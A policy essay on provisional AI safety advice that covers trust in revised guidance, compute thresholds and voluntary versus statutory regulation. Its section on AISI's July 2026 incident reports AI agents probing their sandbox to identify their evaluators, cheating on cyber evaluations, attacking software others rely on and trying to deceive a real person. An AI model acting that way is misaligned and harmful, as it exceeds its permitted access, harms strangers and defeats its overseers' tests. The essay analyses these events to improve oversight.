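The CDC's mask reversal of July 2021 is a rougher test with a real agency. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 31,000 Americans shortly before the reversal and about 33,000 in September. All participants chose between the same three mask policies, and half saw a note identifying the one the CDC recommended. In the earlier survey, the note added 6 points to the 24% support for letting only vaccinated people go without masks. In September, it added 1.5 points to the 68% support for masks for everyone.

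The CDC could therefore still influence opinion after reversing its advice, and its influence was similar among Republicans and Democrats. The smaller effect in September does not prove that the reversal had weakened the agency, because the policy was different and many people inclined to listen to the CDC may already have supported masks. Baxter-King and colleagues measured support for the policy, which can change without any change in trust.

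### Forewarning and early reasons

Gretton and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,399 Americans in November and December 2020. Half of them read a 98-word message before the passages about changed or steady advice. The message explained that better evidence replaces older evidence, asked readers to imagine being a public health authority, and said that guidance based on the best available science "will end up changing". The table shows the average ratings.

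| Rating | Steady advice, no forewarning | Changed advice, no forewarning | Steady advice, forewarning | Changed advice, forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1–7) | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Intention to get vaccinated (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Reminders that advice had changed significantly lowered all three ratings among readers who had not been forewarned, but made no significant difference to any of them among readers who had. But the gap in expertise ratings closed partly because forewarning lowered the rating by 0.29 points when advice had stayed the same, as well as raising it by 0.18 when advice had changed.

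An issuer should therefore consider how likely its advice is to change. If q is the probability of a change, forewarning improves the average expertise rating only if

0.18q > 0.29(1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.40 for trustworthiness and 0.07 for the intention to get vaccinated. These thresholds are rough, because some of the differences behind them could be due to chance.

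Interim guidance as a whole will usually pass even the highest threshold because its issuer expects to replace it, but individual recommendations may not, since the formal version may keep most of them. The NCSC would do better to warn readers about possible changes to its advice on office hours, which it may well drop, than to its advice on keeping logs, which it will almost certainly retain.

The experiment did not strictly test forewarning, because participants received the message months after the mask reversal, before being reminded of it. Gretton and colleagues also combined two studies they had planned separately. In the larger study, the effects often weakened or disappeared under the statistical controls they had originally planned, though the messages had affected one of those controls.

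The forewarning came from the researchers, but readers might treat the same words from a public health official as an excuse. Gretton and colleagues suggest having one person give the forewarning and another announce the change. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* also suggests that a separate source might be more effective.

A brief warning may not be enough. Lyons and colleagues added a caveat about changing evidence to half of their antibiotics messages, and it had no effect on any outcome. Participants apparently did not notice it, so the experiment did not test how they would react to a more prominent one.

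Admitting uncertainty at the start can also limit the loss of trust if the advice proves wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. One group heard that the vaccine was 60% effective, and the other that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Both groups then learned that, according to the most reliable research, it was closer to 40% effective.

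The two groups trusted the government's representative equally at first, and both lost trust after reading the research. The group that had heard the single figure lost more, and its trust ended up 0.34 standard deviations below the other group's.

Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, found a similar benefit in an experiment with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle, and later evidence contradicted it. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that some participants first read a statement that expressed no doubt, while others read that the finding was uncertain, in some cases because few people had received the vaccine or because patients were hard to track. Trust held up better among those who had read about the uncertainty, and explaining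 its cause did not appear to harm trust. Admitting uncertainty also seems to do little harm to trust if nothing goes wrong. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source.

Giving reasons has more mixed effects. Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations*, analysed the responses of 596 Americans to invented advice about disinfecting mobile phones. Everyone first read that officials did not recommend disinfecting phones daily. Half also read that this was because a study had found no benefit, but that the study had tested only landline phones. Then everyone read that new tests on mobile phones had found a benefit and that officials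 now recommended daily disinfection.

| Willingness to disinfect daily before the experiment | Accepted the new advice, no early reasons | Accepted the new advice, early reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 55.0% | 66.8% |
| High | 93.4% | 82.1% |

The reasons helped with reluctant participants, but they seem to have put off those who already wanted to disinfect their phones. The second effect is less certain because its interval just includes no effect. A willing participant might have concluded that officials who rely on a study of landlines are not worth listening to. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related explanation, that people trust a source less when it admits uncertainty about evidence that agrees with their beliefs.

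About 26% of participants were willing at the start, so giving reasons would have raised acceptance of the new advice by about 6 percentage points overall. If slightly more than half had been willing, the overall effect would have been zero. Reasons also made people less likely to accept the original advice.

Wake Forest University's press release about the experiment, *With public health information saying ‘why’ matters*, reported only the benefit among reluctant participants, so anyone who relied on it would think that giving reasons always helps. The experiment itself measured only what people said they would do about an invented problem, and half of the participants were under about 29.

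An AI safety body should still give reasons, because deployers need them to judge whether the advice fits their own systems. It should expect some readers to use those reasons to justify not following the advice. If the NCSC said that its suggestion about office hours drew on an exercise with the misuse filters switched off, a deployer that keeps its filters on might decide to ignore the suggestion.

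### False alarms

Unlike these experiments, research on tornado warnings covers what happens when people respond to real danger. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) used data on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where this ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, with other factors held constant.

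Simmons and Sutter had data on casualties, not on trust or sheltering, so they could not directly test the obvious explanation, that people who have sat through many false alarms stop taking shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also have tornadoes that are harder to forecast, or may differ in other ways the analysis did not capture.

Later surveys disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to protect themselves. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in American counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to report taking protective action, although residents' impressions of the ratio did not match the actual ratio. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's ratio and whether people protected themselves. Respondents thought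 the warnings were more accurate than they were.

A false alarm differs from a revision, because a tornado warning can be reasonable even if no tornado comes. The staffed-hours recommendation can also seem unnecessary, because on most nights it prevents nothing. If the issuer later relaxes it, many firms will regard it as a long false alarm, even if it was right on the evidence available at the time.

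After a tornado warning, residents can usually find out by the next morning whether a tornado came, but a deployer that switched its agents off cannot know what they would have done. The issuer of the guidance can partly fill this gap by publishing near misses from firms that kept their agents running.

### Four histories

An issuer's advice can give it one of four kinds of track record. The effects on trust shown in the table are predictions from the signal-extraction reasoning, not experimental results.

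| History | Pandemic example | Trust in competence | Trust in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and steady | Japan's advice on crowded and closed spaces | Rises slowly | Little change |
| Wrong and corrected | The CDC's advice to disinfect surfaces daily | Falls | Holds if the issuer admits the mistake |
| Wrong and defended | WHO's denial of airborne spread | Falls further when the mistake becomes clear | Falls |
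| Right, with hidden motives | US officials' request to leave masks for health workers | Little change | Falls sharply if the motive comes out |

Gretton and colleagues compared changed advice with steady advice, and Lyons and colleagues compared a reversal with the usual advice. These comparisons can help a body decide whether to issue early advice that it may have to change. They are much less useful after a mistake, because advice that was right from the start is no longer an option. The body must either correct the mistake or defend it, and none of these experiments compares those two choices.

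The vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues comes closest to testing how revised advice affects trust. The government's representative never corrected the announcement, and trust fell heavily in both groups after outside research contradicted it. Leaving a mistake for others to find therefore reduces trust too. A third group, in which the representative announced the lower figure, would have shown how much of that loss a correction could prevent.

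The experiments provide even less evidence about hidden motives. Trump's explanation that he had played down the virus to avoid panic became public only in September 2020, five months after the experiment by Rafkin and colleagues, so their participants could only guess at his motives. Gretton and colleagues' passages on masks did not mention the concern about supplies that Fauci later described. Giving some readers Fauci's explanation would show whether they object more to the motive or to the mistake.

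In Gretton and colleagues' larger experiment, ratings of trustworthiness fell almost as much as ratings of expertise (0.37 and 0.39 points) when readers were not forewarned. The passages contained no evidence of dishonesty, but they left most of the changes unexplained. Readers who don't know why advice changed may suspect both incompetence and deceit, so an issuer that has made an honest mistake benefits from saying exactly what it got wrong.

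### What carries over to AI

None of these studies measured trust in an AI safety body. The NCSC has apparently not replaced its post yet, so there is no revision to study. Anyone applying the findings to AI has to assume that engineers and firms will react somewhat like members of the public answering short online surveys.

Engineers may be more tolerant of revisions because they replace software versions all the time and expect to find faults in the old ones. But they may also be harder to persuade. In the antibiotics experiment, people who thought they knew more than doctors and scientists hardly responded to the new advice, and a deployer's engineers often do know more than an agency about their own systems. They will probably want to see the data behind a change, not just be told that "the evidence has evolved".

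Firms have also paid to comply, whereas nobody in these experiments lost money by following the original advice. The loss depends on how a firm complied. If a safety body relaxes the staffed-hours recommendation, a company that switched its agents off at six can start running them at night and will probably be pleased, but a company that hired night staff will have spent money unnecessarily.

Gretton and colleagues tested only changes towards more caution. They suggest people may be more forgiving when advisers start cautiously and relax their advice later. That seems plausible for the public, but the company with the night staff may well see it differently.

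The person who reads the advice is often not the person who pays to follow it. A security manager may understand why a recommendation changed, while the finance director remembers only the bill. Any measure of deployers' trust should therefore cover both people.

The American survey suggests that disagreement between experts damages trust more than revised advice does. That would be a particular problem for AI safety bodies, because several agencies advise on agents and other organisations may disagree with them, as when ICAEW nearly contradicted AISI on human vigilance. If the NCSC revised its advice but left the guidance it co-authored in May unchanged, deployers could find two conflicting official documents. Agreeing changes with partner agencies first would probably be worth the slight delay, unless the revision was urgent.

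These experiments also provide little evidence about repeated revisions, because they measured people's reactions to one set of messages soon after they read them. If every revision permanently reduced deployers' willingness to follow future advice by 6 points out of 100, the size of the drop in the antibiotics experiment, two revisions a year would reduce it by 30 points in two and a half years. If the effect faded within a few weeks, there would be almost no lasting loss. Lyons and colleagues recommend changing guidelines sparingly because frequent revisions might slowly reduce confidence, but their experiment could not test this.

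A safety body can decide when to issue advice without knowing exactly how much trust a revision would lose, because lost trust is only part of the reversal cost R in the break-even rule. If lost trust made up 10 of the 30 units in the earlier six-month example, doubling it would raise the break-even probability only from 0.47 to 0.52.

Trust can also recover. In 2020 Briscese and Grignani gave half their participants an optional link to the CDC's COVID-19 data. Four months later, 18% of this group reported high trust in the CDC, compared with 12% of the others. In a second experiment, in 2024, people who looked up their local air quality on the Environmental Protection Agency's website became more positive about the agency than people who looked up its regional office did. An AI safety body could try publishing shutdown times from drills, so that deployers could compare their results with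 those of similar firms.

To begin filling the gap in the evidence, the NCSC could ask a sample of deployers to rate its competence and honesty before formal guidance replaces its post, and again one month and six months afterwards. It would also need to ask what each firm had spent on following the interim advice. Without the first survey, it could not tell from a low rating afterwards whether the revision had reduced trust in the NCSC.

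## How AI safety bodies issue provisional advice

Several AI safety bodies, including the NCSC, have given advice before the evidence was settled. They have published at least nine such documents since 2023, counting the NCSC's post, and most carry a label other than "interim".

The oldest example is the Australian government's interim guidance on how public servants should use generative AI, from July 2023. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, together with guidelines on which models the AI Act covers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies issued guidance on AI agents in May 2026. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes completed its first best practice document, on how to test models, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*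 (2026) summarises it. In October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which describes the safeguards it thinks developers most urgently need.

The other two are drafts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST AI 800-1 covers the misuse of powerful models, and NIST AI 800-2 covers benchmark tests of language models. NIST's AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026, AISI was referring to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is probably the same body.

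| Document | Trigger | Time to issue | Label | Stated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, generative AI in government (July 2023) | Release of ChatGPT | About seven months | Interim guidance | General principles |
| NIST AI 800-1 (January 2025) | Executive order of October 2023 | Nine months to the first draft | Second public draft | Existing practice, with admitted gaps |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | AI Act | Just under a year | Code of practice | Work of independent experts and about 1,000 participants |
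| EU guidelines (July 2025) | AI Act | Just under a year | Guidelines | Legal interpretation and a consultation |
| NIST AI 800-2 (January 2026) | No single event | – | Initial public draft | Current testing practice |
| Six agencies, agents (May 2026) | No single event | – | Guidance | Known weaknesses and invented scenarios |
| International network, testing (July 2026) | Members' list of open questions, February 2026 | Five months | Best practice | Members' expertise and NIST AI 800-2 |
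| NCSC, agents (August 2026) | Several incidents | 23 days after AISI stopped its runs | Interim advice | The NCSC's own research |
| AISI, frontier development (October 2026) | Prime minister's speech | 20 days | AISI's view of best practice | Three years of testing and research |

The documents differ less in how long they are meant to last, because hardly any of their issuers addressed the question.

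| Document | Review or expiry date | Version history | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, generative AI in government | No expiry date | Revised November 2023, replaced in 2025 | Advice to public servants |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Deadline for comments only | Drafts of July 2024 and January 2025 | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | Periodic review, no expiry date | Three drafts, then a final text | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
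| EU guidelines | No expiry date | Draft of April 2025, then a final text | Not binding, but they guide enforcement |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Deadline for comments only | First draft | Voluntary |
| Six agencies, agents | None apparent | None apparent | Voluntary, with a disclaimer of liability |
| International network, testing | None apparent; more documents planned | First edition | Voluntary |
| NCSC, agents | None apparent; replacement promised | None apparent | Voluntary |
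| AISI, frontier development | None apparent | None apparent | Voluntary; may inform later standards |

None of the nine documents seems to have an expiry date or to grade its evidence as a GRADE panel would. Only the Australian and NCSC documents are labelled interim, but others are provisional in substance. The six agencies told organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". Nobody has defined maturity, so a deployer cannot tell when this advice stops applying.

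The word "draft" is a clearer warning that a text may change, but it doesn't stop people from building on it. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. According to AISI, its document builds on existing publications, "most notably NIST AI 800-2", which was apparently still a draft. If NIST changes that draft substantially, the network may have to revise a document it has already presented as best practice.

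*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that government institutes were well placed for this work because they combine technical staff with official status and can bring companies and foreign governments together. It considered three possible groupings, one of which included China. The network doesn't include China and is closest to the narrowest of the three.

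### Speed and evidence

The two fastest documents came from British agencies that had research to draw on. A political commitment prompted AISI's document. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister told the United Nations that the UK would work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI, and AISI published 20 days later. AISI also said that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, which is a better reason for haste. The UK had been collecting such practices since the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), prepared for the Bletchley Park summit, and three years later AISI was still working "towards" best practice.

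The six agencies illustrated many of the risks they described with invented scenarios. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Such scenarios show how something could go wrong, but not how often it does. The agencies acknowledged that gaps in the available tests could make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They then recommended dozens of practices without indicating which were well supported.

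Their guidance is also in tension with the NCSC's later post, although the NCSC helped to write both. In May the agencies wrote that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but in August, as Mascellino reports, the NCSC explained how to control higher-risk deployments. The NCSC may have been advising firms that had already decided to go further, but a bank that read both documents could reasonably wonder whether the May limit still applied.

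Two comments on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 suggested ways to be clearer about evidence. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, wanted recommendations that depended on future research to be labelled "aspirational". Their point about feasibility is fair, because developers cannot measure something that nobody knows how to measure. But the label would also give developers an easy excuse to ignore the most demanding advice. A certainty rating would convey the same doubt without implying that the advice can wait. GovAI's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* recommended that developers prepare a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. That would at least let outsiders see which claims rested on tests.

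Within the international network, Canada's institute favours disclosing an evaluation's purpose and methods as fully as possible, while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. France's institute recommends that evaluators with little time first establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. A safety body that did this before every test would already have most of what it needs to define an update trigger.

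Political decisions can also reduce the evidence that readers see. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that officials had told the American testing body to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The halt was apparently incomplete, because in July AISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the American body. Advice that relies on unpublished tests may still be sound, but deployers would have to take it on trust.

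### Australia's interim guidance and its replacement

Australia's guidance is the only one of the nine that was both labelled interim and later replaced. The Digital Transformation Agency and the industry department published it in July 2023, when public servants were already trying out ChatGPT and similar tools. Its two main rules were that staff must be able to explain and take responsibility for their advice and decisions, and must assume that anything they typed into a public tool could become public.

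The two bodies revised the guidance in November 2023. A government-wide policy on AI took effect in September 2024 and placed duties on agencies, but the staff guidance was not replaced until 2025. The interim text therefore lasted a little over two years, about as long as the median recommendation in NICE's COVID-19 guidelines. Readers could tell from the word "interim" that the guidance would change, but the label did not help them plan for it.

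The replacement kept the principle of personal responsibility but apparently let staff use public tools for some routine government information. Australia had begun with a strict rule and relaxed it, which Gretton and colleagues thought people would forgive more easily than tightening a loose one. The strict rule was also easy to reverse, because a public servant who had kept information out of a chatbot could start entering it the next day. Its main drawbacks, which no one seems to have measured, were probably two years of lost convenience and some secret use by staff who ignored it.

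### Thresholds and advice that were overtaken

Training compute, the basis of many governments' thresholds, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models this is roughly

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just below 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties.

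A developer can estimate C before training begins, and so before anyone can test the model. But as training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold corresponds to more capable models. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate it falls by a factor of 2^(36/8), or about 23, in three years. A model as capable as one exactly at the EU threshold in 2023 would need only about 4 × 10²³ operations in 2026, so the presumption would not apply to it. The European Commission can still designate such a model individually, and it can change the threshold.

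Several other thresholds and pieces of advice have been changed or dropped.

| Advice or threshold | What happened | Main cause | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report on models above 10²⁶ operations (October 2023) | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Change of president | The government lost a source of evidence |
| US export rule for AI chips and model weights (January 2025) | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 | Change of president | Firms' preparations wasted |
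| EU draft test for a general-purpose model, 10²² operations (April 2025) | The Commission raised it to 10²³ in July 2025 | Probably the consultation | Small, since nobody had yet had to comply |
| EU systemic-risk threshold, 10²⁵ operations (2024) | Still in force but partly overtaken | More efficient training and greater use of compute after training | Some capable models escape the presumption |
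| Australia's ten AI guardrails (September 2024) | The government replaced the voluntary version in October 2025 and dropped plans for a mandatory one that December | Change of policy | Early adopters had to match their work to a new text |
| AISI's use of open internet access in some cyber tests | AISI tightened it after July 2026 | More capable models | An incident and about two months without its riskiest tests |

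The costs are only described here because apparently nobody has added them up. The export rule probably wasted the most effort. The Commerce Department issued it as an "interim final rule", which has legal force while the department is still considering comments, and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which left companies that had prepared early worse off than those that had waited.

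Politics caused three of these six changes. New evidence played a larger part in the pandemic cases, though both sets are selections of well-known changes. An AI safety body cannot write an update trigger for an election, but it can tell deployers which of its recommendations, such as logging what agents do, would be worth following under any government.

The EU's change from 10²² to 10²³ was the least disruptive because it happened at the draft stage. With 15 trillion tokens of training data, the lower threshold would have covered a model with little more than 100 million parameters, far smaller than those that worry regulators. The higher threshold corresponds to about a billion parameters.

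GovAI wanted NIST to include capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. These correspond more closely to the danger, but they can also go out of date. AISI's *Updates on AI Security Institute work* lists a 2026 study in which an agent's measured capability changed when it was allowed to use more compute during a test. A model might therefore be below a threshold when tested with little compute but above it when tested with more. An issuer that sets a capability threshold needs to state the compute limit for testing and reconsider it as computing becomes cheaper.

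California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, deals with thresholds that become outdated better than most laws do. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend every year whether to update that definition, though the legislature can ignore the recommendation. Much still depends on how the state carries out the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

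### How AISI handled its own mistake

AISI's July 2026 incident was a failure of judgement, and its response is the best recent example of an AI safety body admitting an error. Cyber Daily dates the public report to 4 August, a week after the security alert. Before publishing, AISI informed GitHub, where the agent had approached the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI also published a technical report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long.

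In its public report, AISI openly acknowledged that it had misjudged open internet access and that there were things it still didn't know. It wrote that it had not told the agents to avoid misusing the internet, because such instructions had not clearly been necessary with earlier models.

AISI was less critical of itself in places. It wrote that it had "identified this behaviour through our own procedures", which is true, but those procedures were general security monitoring that caught the activity days after it began. It also described the episode as exactly what it exists to uncover, though an evaluator should preferably find such behaviour before an agent has tried to deceive a real person.

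According to AISI's list of its publications, an agent it tested in a sandbox in April worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the agents' unsanctioned activity began, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger's software, but either finding could have led AISI to reconsider open internet access, though apparently none of its rules required this.

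AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring that could flag or block an agent's actions, and a review of how it designs its tests. On 1 October, 65 days after the alert, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had made the three changes, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation work. It described these changes as the first phase and set out the remaining work.

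The pause closely resembles the staffed-hours recommendation because both restrict an activity until its controls improve. AISI named its conditions and announced when it had met them, but they only required it to make changes, while the recommendation also calls for controls to be shown to work. AISI was also judging its own progress. In August it wrote that it intended METR to carry out an independent review, whose scope the two were still discussing, but no such review seems to have appeared by early December.

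AISI kept publishing on the problem in the meantime. On 28 September it released a simulation of the incident's most serious behaviour, an attack on software that other people rely on. The simulation let AISI test new models for this behaviour without putting strangers at risk. In these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than the company's earlier models. On 23 October AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

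Nobody seems to have measured how the admission affected trust in AISI. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. That is hard to believe in AISI's case, because the report embarrassed the institute and interrupted its work. Under the signal-extraction model, an admission that harms the speaker should be more convincing than a reassurance. But someone who already expects officials and AI companies to exaggerate may doubt even such an admission.

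### How voluntary advice acquires force

Readers may come to treat the NCSC's post as compulsory, even though no court can fine a company simply for ignoring it. A week after the post appeared, a British technology consultancy published *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). Heaton told clients that the guidance was interim and that formal guidance would replace it, but a manager who read only the headline would have seen the guidance called "rules".

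Buyers can make voluntary advice binding by writing it into their contracts. The UK government has long required suppliers for some of its contracts to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic security measures that is optional for other companies. In its incident report, AISI encouraged organisations to require the certificate throughout their supply chains. If a large customer required staffed hours in the same way, a small supplier that refused would lose the contract, even if the advice was officially optional.

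Insurers can have a similar effect. They have few past claims for pricing the risks of AI agents, so an official list of precautions is a convenient substitute. A firm that hasn't followed the list may pay more for cover or fail to get it. Unlike the safety body, an insurer has little reason to drop a requirement promptly when the evidence for it weakens, because the insurer doesn't pay for the precaution.

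Courts can use advice to decide what a careful firm would have done. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had heard the forecasts on working radios. No law required the radios, and most tug owners did not supply them. The appeal court still held the owner responsible, because the precaution was cheap and the danger serious. A court could reason similarly about a company whose AI agent harmed someone overnight while nobody was watching. The case for liability would be stronger if an official body had recommended staffed hours, but less so if it had labelled that advice conditional, with very low certainty.

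Firms carry most of the legal risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners accept no liability for losses caused by reliance on their guidance, so a company cannot expect compensation from them if the advice turns out to be bad. If the advice is good and the company ignores it, the company may have to defend that decision in court. Cautious lawyers will often recommend following the advice even if the company's engineers think it is wrong.

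Legislators can at least keep outdated advice from becoming fixed in law. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a defence in some lawsuits over data breaches if their security reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's, and gives them a year to adapt when the framework changes. An insurer's or customer's contract could similarly require compliance with "the current version" of the staffed-hours recommendation, with time to adjust, instead of copying its text.

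Developers don't have to sign the EU's code of practice, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies are still subject to the Act and have to show in some other way that they meet the duties covered by the parts they didn't sign. Some of the code's terms are vague. For instance, it calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

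### The case for staying voluntary

AISI wrote in October 2026 that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with industry on best practice that could later inform formal standards. Waiting to set standards makes sense while the practices are still unproven and may need correcting. AISI also depends on developers' cooperation because it has no power to demand access to their models. Even so, its tests of unreleased models found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

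The think tank RAND has described a model of self-regulation in which officials help companies develop security standards and share intelligence and expertise with them. The United States has moved in that direction. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026, weeks after AI agents had breached companies. In October the White House and several leading developers released a joint commitment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but finds it leaves several questions unanswered.

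Voluntary arrangements with a government can be less voluntary than they look. Shortly before the testing framework was finished, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) raised doubts about whether it would be truly voluntary. A developer that wants government contracts may find it unwise to refuse. This pressure makes compliance more likely, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that a law would normally provide.

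Other commitments have been easier to neglect. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety policies for their most capable models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 companies had published one by December 2025. The other eight had not kept the promise, so a safety body could not rely on it to learn about them.

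AISI's own access to models is also uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. AISI still had some access, since its December 2026 publication, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, includes results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. But because AISI may lose access at any time, it cannot promise deployers that it will notice when its advice has gone out of date.

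### The case for statutory duties

That uncertainty is central to *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. The report praises AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and public testers disagree about safety. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and calls for a strategy that combines targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and international cooperation.

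Five of the ten gaps mainly concern information: access to models, independent checks of safety claims, evidence before release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. New duties in these areas would resemble the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour. Closing other gaps, such as the lack of power to halt a model's deployment, would require substantive rules, which need stronger evidence or tighter limits on their use.

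The committee acknowledges a practical weakness in its proposals. Most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access to the British market conditional on compliance, but a developer might then release its models in Britain later or not at all. And anyone can copy a model whose weights are public, whatever duties its developer has.

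Predictability is another argument for law. *Check Before Launch*, from the American think tank Third Way, argues that arbitrary official responses slow innovation and undermine public trust, and proposes mandatory reviews before release. It supports this mainly with argument rather than evidence, and the history of the American export rule suggests that binding measures can be unpredictable too. Australia's record suggests the same. Australia dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails in December 2025 but was considering statutory duties again by November 2026.

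A statute may also be too rigid for provisional measures. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would create binding federal standards that could never fall below a level already set. That protects the standards from lobbying, but it could also make it hard to remove a safeguard that turned out to be useless. The blueprint has an expiry date after nine years, but METR's time horizon doubles in months, so that is far too long to be the main check on whether individual standards still work.

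Giving advice the force of law makes it harder to reverse, which weighs against doing so under the break-even rule. Legal force may also increase the benefit, because careful firms would no longer lose ground to rivals that ignored the advice. Legal duties to report incidents and admit testers seem justified on present evidence, since they would still produce useful information if agents proved safer than expected. The staffed-hours recommendation should stay voluntary while nobody can estimate how many incidents it prevents.

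British health and safety law offers a possible model for combining legal duties with provisional guidance. Employers have general legal duties, and approved codes of practice explain how to meet them. If an employer is prosecuted and did not follow the relevant code, it has to show that it met the duty in some other way. An AI law could require deployers to be able to stop an agent promptly, while a code marked with its date recommended running agents only when staff are on duty as one way to do so. A firm with reliable automatic shutdown could then run its agents all night, and the issuer could revise the code without asking Parliament to change the duty.
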